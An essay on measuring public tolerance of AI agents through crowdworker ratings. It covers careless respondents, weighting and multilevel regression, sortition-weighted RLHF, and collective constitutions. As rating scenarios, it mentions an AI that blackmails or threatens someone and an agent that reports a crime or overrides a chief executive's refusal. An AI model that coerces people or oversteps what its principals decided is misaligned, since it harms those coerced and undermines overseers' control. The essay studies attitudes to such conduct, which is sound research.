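The question's format affects g, the share of careless respondents who answer "acceptable". If they agree with whatever they see, g is 100% and a true rate of 3% is measured as 12.7%. If they always click the first answer and it happens to be "unacceptable", g is zero and the measured rate is 2.7%.

Survey errors have inflated estimates of public support for political violence. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) found a median of 18.5% support for partisan violence in existing estimates. Their own median was 2.9%, after they made the questions less ambiguous and dealt with disengaged respondents. Disengagement had also inflated the relationship between support for violence and other traits by a factor of four. Similarly, if young people in a panel answered carelessly more often, they would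 seem more tolerant of AI blackmail even if their views matched everyone else's.

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the share of careless respondents. In an opt-in survey described by Pew Research Center (2024), 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share is practically zero, so cg must be about 12%. Careless respondents therefore made up about 24% of the group if they said yes half the time, or 12% if they said yes to everything.

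Questions about AI can have a similar floor. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) reports an April survey of 1,082 US citizens from its opt-in panel. Of those surveyed, 2% would allow publicly available AI tools to generate sexually explicit content of children, and 4% would allow them to give instructions for or encourage self-harm. A few of these people may have meant it, but if a survey of this kind found that 3% tolerate blackmail by an AI, careless answers could account for the entire result.

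Random clicking seems to have been uncommon in the YouGov survey. Only 1% of respondents chose "prefer not to say", one of the four answers to the question about content involving children. People clicking at random would choose it a quarter of the time, so they could have made up at most about 4% of respondents. Carelessness evidently varies a lot between surveys, so researchers need to measure it in each one.

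This complicates any direct comparison of crowdworkers with the public, because the more representative samples in the nine-sample study were often less careful. Suppose that 3% of both groups would accept an AI's threat, and that careless respondents, who approve half the time, make up 2% of the crowd pool and 15% of the population sample. Measured tolerance would be about 4% among crowdworkers and 10% among the public. Crowdworkers would appear stricter than the public even though the two groups agree.

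### Is the crowd's tolerance level too high or too low?

The known differences push in several directions, and some affect the tolerance level and the overreach penalty differently.

| Feature of a crowd pool | Likely effect on the tolerance level | Likely effect on the overreach penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Feels less threatened by AI | Raises it | Lowers it if the difference is mainly about coercive acts |
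| Uses AI more | Raises it, probably slightly | Could raise it |
| Leans liberal | Depends on the AI's cause | Depends on the AI's cause |
| Is younger | Lowers it for reporting; unclear for threats | Unclear |
| Contains careless raters | Raises it for acts that few people accept | Lowers it |

Eriksson and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the effect of AI use. People with more experience of AI found its various uses more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.22, so a person one standard deviation higher in experience would be about 0.22 standard deviations higher in acceptance. In the Sentience Institute's samples, 64% of Prolific participants had talked to an AI or robot, compared with 29% of Ipsos participants. That gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which would make the Prolific pool about 0.165 standard deviations more accepting.

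If people's underlying acceptance follows a bell curve, a shift of that size would turn a true tolerance of 10% into about 13%, or 25% into about 30%. This calculation relies on two different measures of experience and assumes that the correlation applies to coercive acts. Experience may not cause the greater acceptance, since people who already like AI are more likely to use it. In the Sentience Institute's surveys, people with direct experience of AI tended to feel more threatened by it, which would lower their tolerance rather than raise it.

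The gap in experience may also have changed since 2024. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of US adults who use AI chatbots had risen to 49% by February 2026. In YouGov's April survey, 21% used AI tools at least daily, but 31% never used them. A crowd pool is most likely to miss the people who never use AI.

The lower perceived threat among Prolific users probably has a small effect too. Across the organisational uses of AI in Eriksson and colleagues' study, a drop of 10 percentage points in the share of people who called a use risky went with a rise of only 0.16 points on the seven-point acceptability scale. This comparison is between uses of AI rather than between people, so it gives only a rough idea of the effect's size.

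For open coercion, such as threats and blackmail, these differences mostly make a crowd pool look more tolerant than the public. If only 5% of a careful crowd pool find blackmail by an AI acceptable, the share of the public that does is probably small too. This argument is weaker when liberals dislike the AI's cause. It could also fail if older, more religious and less educated people, who are scarce in crowd pools, are more willing to see force used against wrongdoers, as their views on the death penalty might suggest.

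The same argument doesn't work for reporting crimes. Experience with AI might make crowdworkers more comfortable with an agent that contacts the authorities, but their youth seems to make them warier of it. Public support also ranges from about a third to three-quarters, depending on the question. A crowd figure of, say, 40% therefore isn't enough to tell even whether most of the public would approve.

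### Is the overreach penalty more reliable?

Some errors cancel in the penalty. Let a be the true share who approve of the permitted act, and t the share who approve of the coercive one. If c and g are the same for both versions, the cg terms drop out:

observed penalty = (1 − c)(a − t)

With 10% careless respondents, a true fall in approval from 70% to 3% appears as a fall from 68% to 7.7%. The penalty shrinks from 67 points to about 60, which wouldn't change the conclusion. The proportional result is distorted more, since approval appears to fall to 11% of its original level when it actually falls to 4%.

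Random assignment should give both versions a similar number of careless people at the start. The numbers may diverge if the coercive story is longer, because some people will stop reading. If 5% of those who see the permitted version and 15% of those who see the coercive one are careless, the same true penalty of 67 points appears as 59.

When almost nobody accepts the coercive act, general warmth towards AI probably changes the measured penalty for coercion, which is the gap in approval between the permitted and coercive versions. Suppose 65% of the public approve of the permitted version and 5% approve of the coercive one. If crowdworkers' underlying acceptance were 0.165 standard deviations higher, their approval rates would be about 71% and 7%. The penalty would be 64 points among crowdworkers and 60 among the public, so crowdworkers would seem to punish overreach more heavily even though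 they like AI more.

Crowdworkers could instead be less alarmed by coercion specifically, perhaps because they have rated many stories about misbehaving AI. This would make their approval fall less when an AI coerces someone, but no study has measured whether it happens. However, average effects in survey experiments usually carry over from crowdworkers to the public, and people in the robot studies also objected to threats and force. If a study finds that blackmail makes crowdworkers' approval of an AI collapse, the public's approval very likely collapses too, even if the size of the fall differs by several points.

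Mild overreach is a harder case, because the true penalty could be close to zero or even negative. The nurse experiment suggests that people sometimes accept a machine that breaks its orders to protect someone. In the Claude simulation, the AI was permitted to drop the matter once the chief executive had said no, and some people would presumably think worse of an AI that did so. If the public were split almost evenly between the two courses, an error of a few points would be enough for a crowd study to report a penalty when the public preferred the overreach.

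## Can weighting or selecting raters close the gap?

Weighting and quotas can remove the part of the gap that comes from traits measured in both the raters and the public. The size of that part depends on the question. In 2013, adjusting for nine traits removed most of the difference between MTurk workers and the public on many political opinions, but measured traits explained under 5% of the gap between Prolific participants and the public in moral concern for AI.

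Machine learning researchers typically don't correct for unrepresentative raters, according to a conference course by Eckman and colleagues. Correcting is difficult partly because each item in a large dataset gets only about three ratings, too few to represent a population.

### Quotas, weights and group models

Developers apply quotas when they recruit raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) advises them to define their target population before setting quotas, and to recruit through several channels to reach groups that any single channel would miss.

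Researchers apply weights after collecting the ratings. In post-stratification, each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. This becomes difficult with many traits, because some combinations will have no raters. Raking avoids the problem by adjusting the weights until the totals for each trait, rather than each combination, match the population's. Propensity weighting estimates each person's chance of being in the sample and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to be included.

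A third approach is to estimate each group's view with a statistical model and recombine the estimates by population share. Kennedy and Gelman (2019), in *Know your population and know your model*, explain the usual version, multilevel regression and post-stratification:

1. Record the raters' traits, and find out how many people in the population have each combination of them.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the answer from the traits.
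3. Use it to estimate the average answer for each combination.
4. Average those estimates, counting each combination by its size in the population.

If N is the number of people with a given combination and θ is their estimated average answer, the last step is

population estimate = sum of (N × θ) / sum of N

The "multilevel" part helps with small groups. Suppose a pool contains three women over 75 without a degree, and all three judge an AI's threat acceptable. Post-stratification alone would estimate that 100% of such women do. A multilevel model moves the estimate towards the answers of other groups, and moves it further when the group has fewer raters.

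The method can also estimate an overreach penalty. Kennedy and Gelman recommend letting an experiment's effect vary between groups before averaging over the population. The sample must include the relevant variety of people, because a model fitted only to undergraduates can't estimate how pensioners react to a coercive AI.

### The assumption they share

All of these methods assume that, within each group, people who take part think like people who don't. Kennedy and Gelman call this "equivalence". In Bethlehem's bias formula, this means the covariance between whether people take part and how they answer has to be zero within every group, even if it isn't zero overall.

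The assumption often fails. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) tested raking, propensity weighting and matching, which keeps the respondents most similar to people in a population dataset. It used more than 30,000 opt-in interviews and checked the results against federal surveys on 24 questions. The average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting, and no method got it below 6, so even the best one removed only about 30% of the error.

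The choice of traits mattered more than the choice of method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the basic demographics cut the average error by another 1.4 points, while no complex method improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. The extra traits helped most on political engagement, where they and the demographics together cut the error from 22.3 points to 10.6, but they made estimates of personal finances slightly worse. Interviewing 8,000 people instead of 2,000 improved the best result by only 0.2 points.

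Chatbot use is an obvious trait to add when weighting ratings of AI. The census doesn't record it, but Pew Research Center's probability panel does, so a researcher could ask raters Pew's question with the same wording and weight the ratings so that chatbot use matches Pew's figures. This may not be enough, because experience with AI was among the traits that failed to explain the Prolific gap.

### What large weights cost

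Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few people's answers count for a lot. Zipf and Valliant (2026), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, give the most common formula for the loss, due to the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (variance of the weights) / (average weight)²

The effective sample size is the number of raters divided by the design effect, and it gives the size of a simple random sample with the same precision. In the earlier invented example, 80% of the pool had a weight of 0.625 and 20% had a weight of 2.5. The design effect is 1.56, so 1,000 raters have an effective sample size of 640. That is a modest loss of precision for removing 3 of the 8 points of bias.

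Weighting reduces precision more sharply when a group is scarce among the raters. Suppose people over 70 who never use AI are 8% of the public but only 4 of the 1,000 raters. Each of the four would get a weight of 20, and the effective sample size would fall to about 408. If one of them changed their mind, the result would move by 2 percentage points. Researchers often cap weights to prevent this, which leaves the scarce group underrepresented.

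Kish's formula can exaggerate the loss of precision from weighting when the weights are closely related to the answer. In one of Zipf and Valliant's examples, about spending by mental health organisations, Kish's formula gives a design effect of 6.3, while a formula that accounts for the relationship gives 0.7. Neither figure measures bias, so an estimate from a large effective sample can still be badly wrong.

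Heavy weights also magnify careless answers. If one of those four older raters clicks at random, those answers distort the result 20 times as much as they would without weighting. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) argues that researchers using opt-in samples must correct for insincere answers as well as for who took part. It warns that simply deleting the people who gave insincere answers may make matters worse. That could happen because these people are concentrated in certain groups, so deleting them changes the makeup of the sample.

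### Weighting the data that trains a model

A developer can apply the same arithmetic to training data by duplicating the ratings of underrepresented people. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, using simulated annotators based on real labels for 3,000 tweets. Half of the simulated population was quick to see offensive language and half was slow. One pool supplied six labels per tweet from the slow type and only three from the quick type. The weights were 0.75 for the slow type and 1.5 for the quick type, or 1 and 2 after rescaling, so the researchers used each label from the quick type twice.

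They then trained a language model on each version of the data. Models trained on the unbalanced pools gave probabilities that poorly matched the share of people who would find a tweet offensive. Copying the scarce labels fixed most of this mismatch. But the models' yes-or-no answers were about equally accurate whichever pool they were trained on, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice that the pool was unbalanced.

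On the full set of tweets, the correction didn't help with hate speech, which was much rarer than offensive language. It worked better on tweets that divided the annotators. This suggests that copying labels would help more in judging disputed cases of mild overreach by an AI than in judging blackmail, which few people are likely to accept.

The simulation also made the equivalence assumption true by design, because it drew the annotators of each type at random from that type. Real raters may differ from other people in their group, and copying their labels would copy that difference.

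### Training on a panel chosen by lottery

Citizens' assemblies use sortition, or selection by lottery, to form a small group that resembles the population. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied sortition to PRISM, a dataset in which crowdworkers scored chatbot responses and reported their backgrounds. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's preferences.

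The researchers selected a panel from a pool of 1,394 PRISM participants. They counted a preference whenever a participant had scored one response above another in the same turn of a conversation, however small the difference. They set quotas to match the panel to US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category could miss its target by up to a tenth, so a group making up 20% of the population could fill between 18% and 22% of the panel. The largest panel that met every quota had 145 members.

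Many different panels of 145 would meet the requirements, and an algorithm called LEXIMIN sets the chance of drawing each one. It maximizes the lowest chance any rater has of being selected, then the next lowest, and so on. Raters who are identical on all seven traits have the same chance.

Training reduces a number called the loss, which is high when the model disagrees with raters' choices. For a single comparison, the loss here is

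−log σ(0.1 × m)

where m is how much further the model leans towards the preferred response than it did before training, measured in log-probabilities. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as m rises. Let Lᵢ be the average loss over all of rater i's comparisons. Using an average gives someone who made 200 comparisons no more say than someone who made ten.

In the **Hard Panel** method, the lottery draws one panel and the model learns only from its members. With k = 145 seats,

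hard loss = (1/k) × sum of Lᵢ over the panel's members

In the **Soft Panel** method, the model learns from everyone in the pool, but each rater counts in proportion to their chance of selection, πᵢ:

soft loss = (1/k) × sum of πᵢLᵢ over the whole pool

On average, the hard loss equals the soft loss. Rater i is on the panel with probability πᵢ. They add Lᵢ/k to the hard loss when they are on the panel and nothing when they aren't, so their average contribution is πᵢLᵢ/k. Summing this over all raters gives the soft loss. Every panel has k seats, so the probabilities πᵢ sum to k. The weights πᵢ/k therefore sum to 1, which makes the soft loss a weighted average of the raters' losses.

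For example, a pool has three young raters and one older rater, and a panel of two must include one of each. The older rater is always on the panel, so their chance of selection is 1, and each young rater's is 1/3. If the young raters' losses are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and the older rater's is 0.8, the three possible panels have hard losses of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85, which average 0.70. The soft loss is ½ × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.8), also 0.70.

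This equality holds for a given model's loss averaged over all possible panels. The loss on any single panel can be well above or below that average, as in the example, so training on one panel may not produce the same model as the Soft Panel method.

### Results against a public constitution

Sana and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, starting from the model before it had been trained to act as a chatbot. They judged the results against a 75-clause list of principles from an earlier public input exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, for a total of 15,000 rankings.

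| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average number of rivals beaten (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's matched US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Whole pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

The Hard Panel model beat the whole-pool model in 61.8% of head-to-head comparisons and the matched US sample's model in 57.6%. The Soft Panel model beat the whole-pool model in 52.0%. The ranking was the same for two smaller Llama models, and the Soft Panel's advantage grew with model size.

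Sana and colleagues conclude that representative panels bring a model closer to the public's values. The results fit that conclusion, but the Hard Panel's large lead could have other explanations. Among the four trained models, those with less data did better. All four trained for the same number of steps, so the Hard Panel model saw each comparison about 20 times and the whole-pool model only twice. Repetition might make an untrained model answer more like a chatbot, which a judge could reward whatever the raters' values were. The researchers retrained the two small-data models with fewer steps and the order held, but the Hard Panel model still saw each comparison about 12 times. The comparison didn't include a model trained on 145 raters picked without quotas, which would help to settle this.

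The panel's nationality also raises doubts, since only 56 of its 145 members were in the US and 27 were in the UK. The quotas made the panel resemble Americans in age or religion, but a 60-year-old British Christian may have quite different views from an American of the same age and religion. If the test measured closeness to American values, it is surprising that this panel beat PRISM's own US sample.

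The Soft Panel is a fairer test of weighting because its model used the same comparisons as the whole-pool model. Its advantage was small, and demographic weighting may not explain all of it, since the method also removed the extra weight that raters with more comparisons had in the whole-pool model.

GPT-5.2's rankings were consistent with one another, but they all came from one model. It also chose the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time. A bias of that size could account for a 52% win rate if one of the models being compared tended to write more. Human judges would be a better test, particularly if they came from the public whose values the constitution is supposed to express.

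The seven quotas leave out politics and experience with AI, two of the traits on which crowdworkers differ most from the public. They also apply to one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right numbers of older people and graduates even if nearly all its older members had degrees. A panel drawn by lottery from PRISM also can't include people who would never join Prolific.

### Asking the public directly

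The 75 clauses come from an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project. At the time, Anthropic's staff wrote the "constitution", a list of principles that the company trained its Claude models to follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how members of the public wrote an alternative.

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching on race. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* announcement, participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without these conditions, people were confused and wrote off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues expected little bias from the filter because 58%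 of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required more than having heard of it, so it probably excluded a large part of the public. Sana and colleagues therefore tested their panels against a standard produced by an opt-in sample of people interested in AI.

Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. Software sorted the participants into two groups by voting pattern, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. They kept statements above roughly 0.72, a cutoff that gave the public constitution as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's.

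This scoring protects a minority to some extent. Suppose one group has 80% of the participants. A statement with 95% support in that group and 50% in the other has 86% support overall, but scores only 0.48 and fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is a reasonable description because a minority gets this protection only if the software detects it as a group. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that the process has no formal guarantees, and recommends borrowing from voting rules designed to elect several winners.

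About half the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's version, and did about as well at language and maths. To compare how helpful and harmless the models were, the researchers went back to vendor raters, hired from Surge AI.

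The exercise offers little guidance on coercion. Moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything, but that reason no longer holds for agents that can send email. The public endorsed a principle, borrowed from Isaac Asimov, against letting a person come to harm "through inaction". That principle could favour an agent that threatens someone to prevent harm. Participants voted on each principle separately, so nobody asked them which should take priority when two conflict.

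OpenAI's collective alignment project asked roughly 1,000 people to review specific cases instead of general principles. About a third lived in the US, and the rest came from countries including Mexico, South Africa and India. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. Three of the four responses to each prompt were written to reflect different opinions, which reduces the risk that none of them is what a participant wants. Participants disagreed with the company's document mainly over political and sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI rejected some of their suggested changes, on principle or as impractical, and did not check its final proposals with them.

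A later OpenAI dataset, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring tolerance. It includes both people's preferences and their reasons for them. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) explains that participants could rank responses by personal preference and by what would be best for the world, and could flag any response as unacceptable. Unlike a ranking alone, a flag distinguishes an act that someone would forbid from one they only like less than the alternatives.

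Another option is to start from surveys that are already representative. *PLURAL* (2026) generates preference data from the answers of 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories to long-running surveys of values. These surveys have much better samples than any crowd platform. But their questions are about human life in general, so someone still has to work out what a person's views on religion or authority imply about an AI that makes threats. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also found that national differences in such surveys didn't carry over well to everyday chatbot requests.

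### Should the majority decide?

Some people would object that closing the gap is the wrong goal, because what an AI may do shouldn't depend on a vote. Majorities can be unjust, as in an example from Eckman and colleagues' course, where a straight majority rates anti-gay tweets as safe even though they harm gay people.

Majorities can also be uninformed. OpenAI's participants judged one conversation at a time and had little reason to think about effects at scale, such as mass political persuasion. Likewise, someone who approves of an AI blackmailing one fraudster may not have considered what would happen if millions of AI agents did the same.

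Better ways of asking people can close part of the gap. *What are human values* (2024) reports a trial in which 500 Americans considered which values were wisest for an AI to follow on divisive subjects. On abortion advice, the values of women who had sought such advice often ranked highest, although nobody had named them as experts beforehand. About 89% of participants thought the outcome was fair, even if their own value hadn't won. This is encouraging, but the trial covered only three prompts.

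A poll can't show whether blackmail is justified, but it still matters who the raters are. Being unrepresentative doesn't make a young, liberal pool of graduates wiser or fairer, and a developer that trains on their ratings is still adopting somebody's values. If 60% of its raters approve of an agent reporting a crime without permission, the developer may have good reasons to forbid it anyway, but it needs to know whether the public shares its raters' view.

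The right population may not be the general public either. For the tweets, a developer might reasonably give more weight to the ratings of gay people, who bear the harm. This is defensible if the developer does it openly and records who did the rating, which few have done since 2022. Xu and colleagues suggest courts as a model, where judges issue one binding decision and publish the dissents. A developer could similarly set one rule for its agents and keep each rater's answer and background, so that others can see who disagreed.
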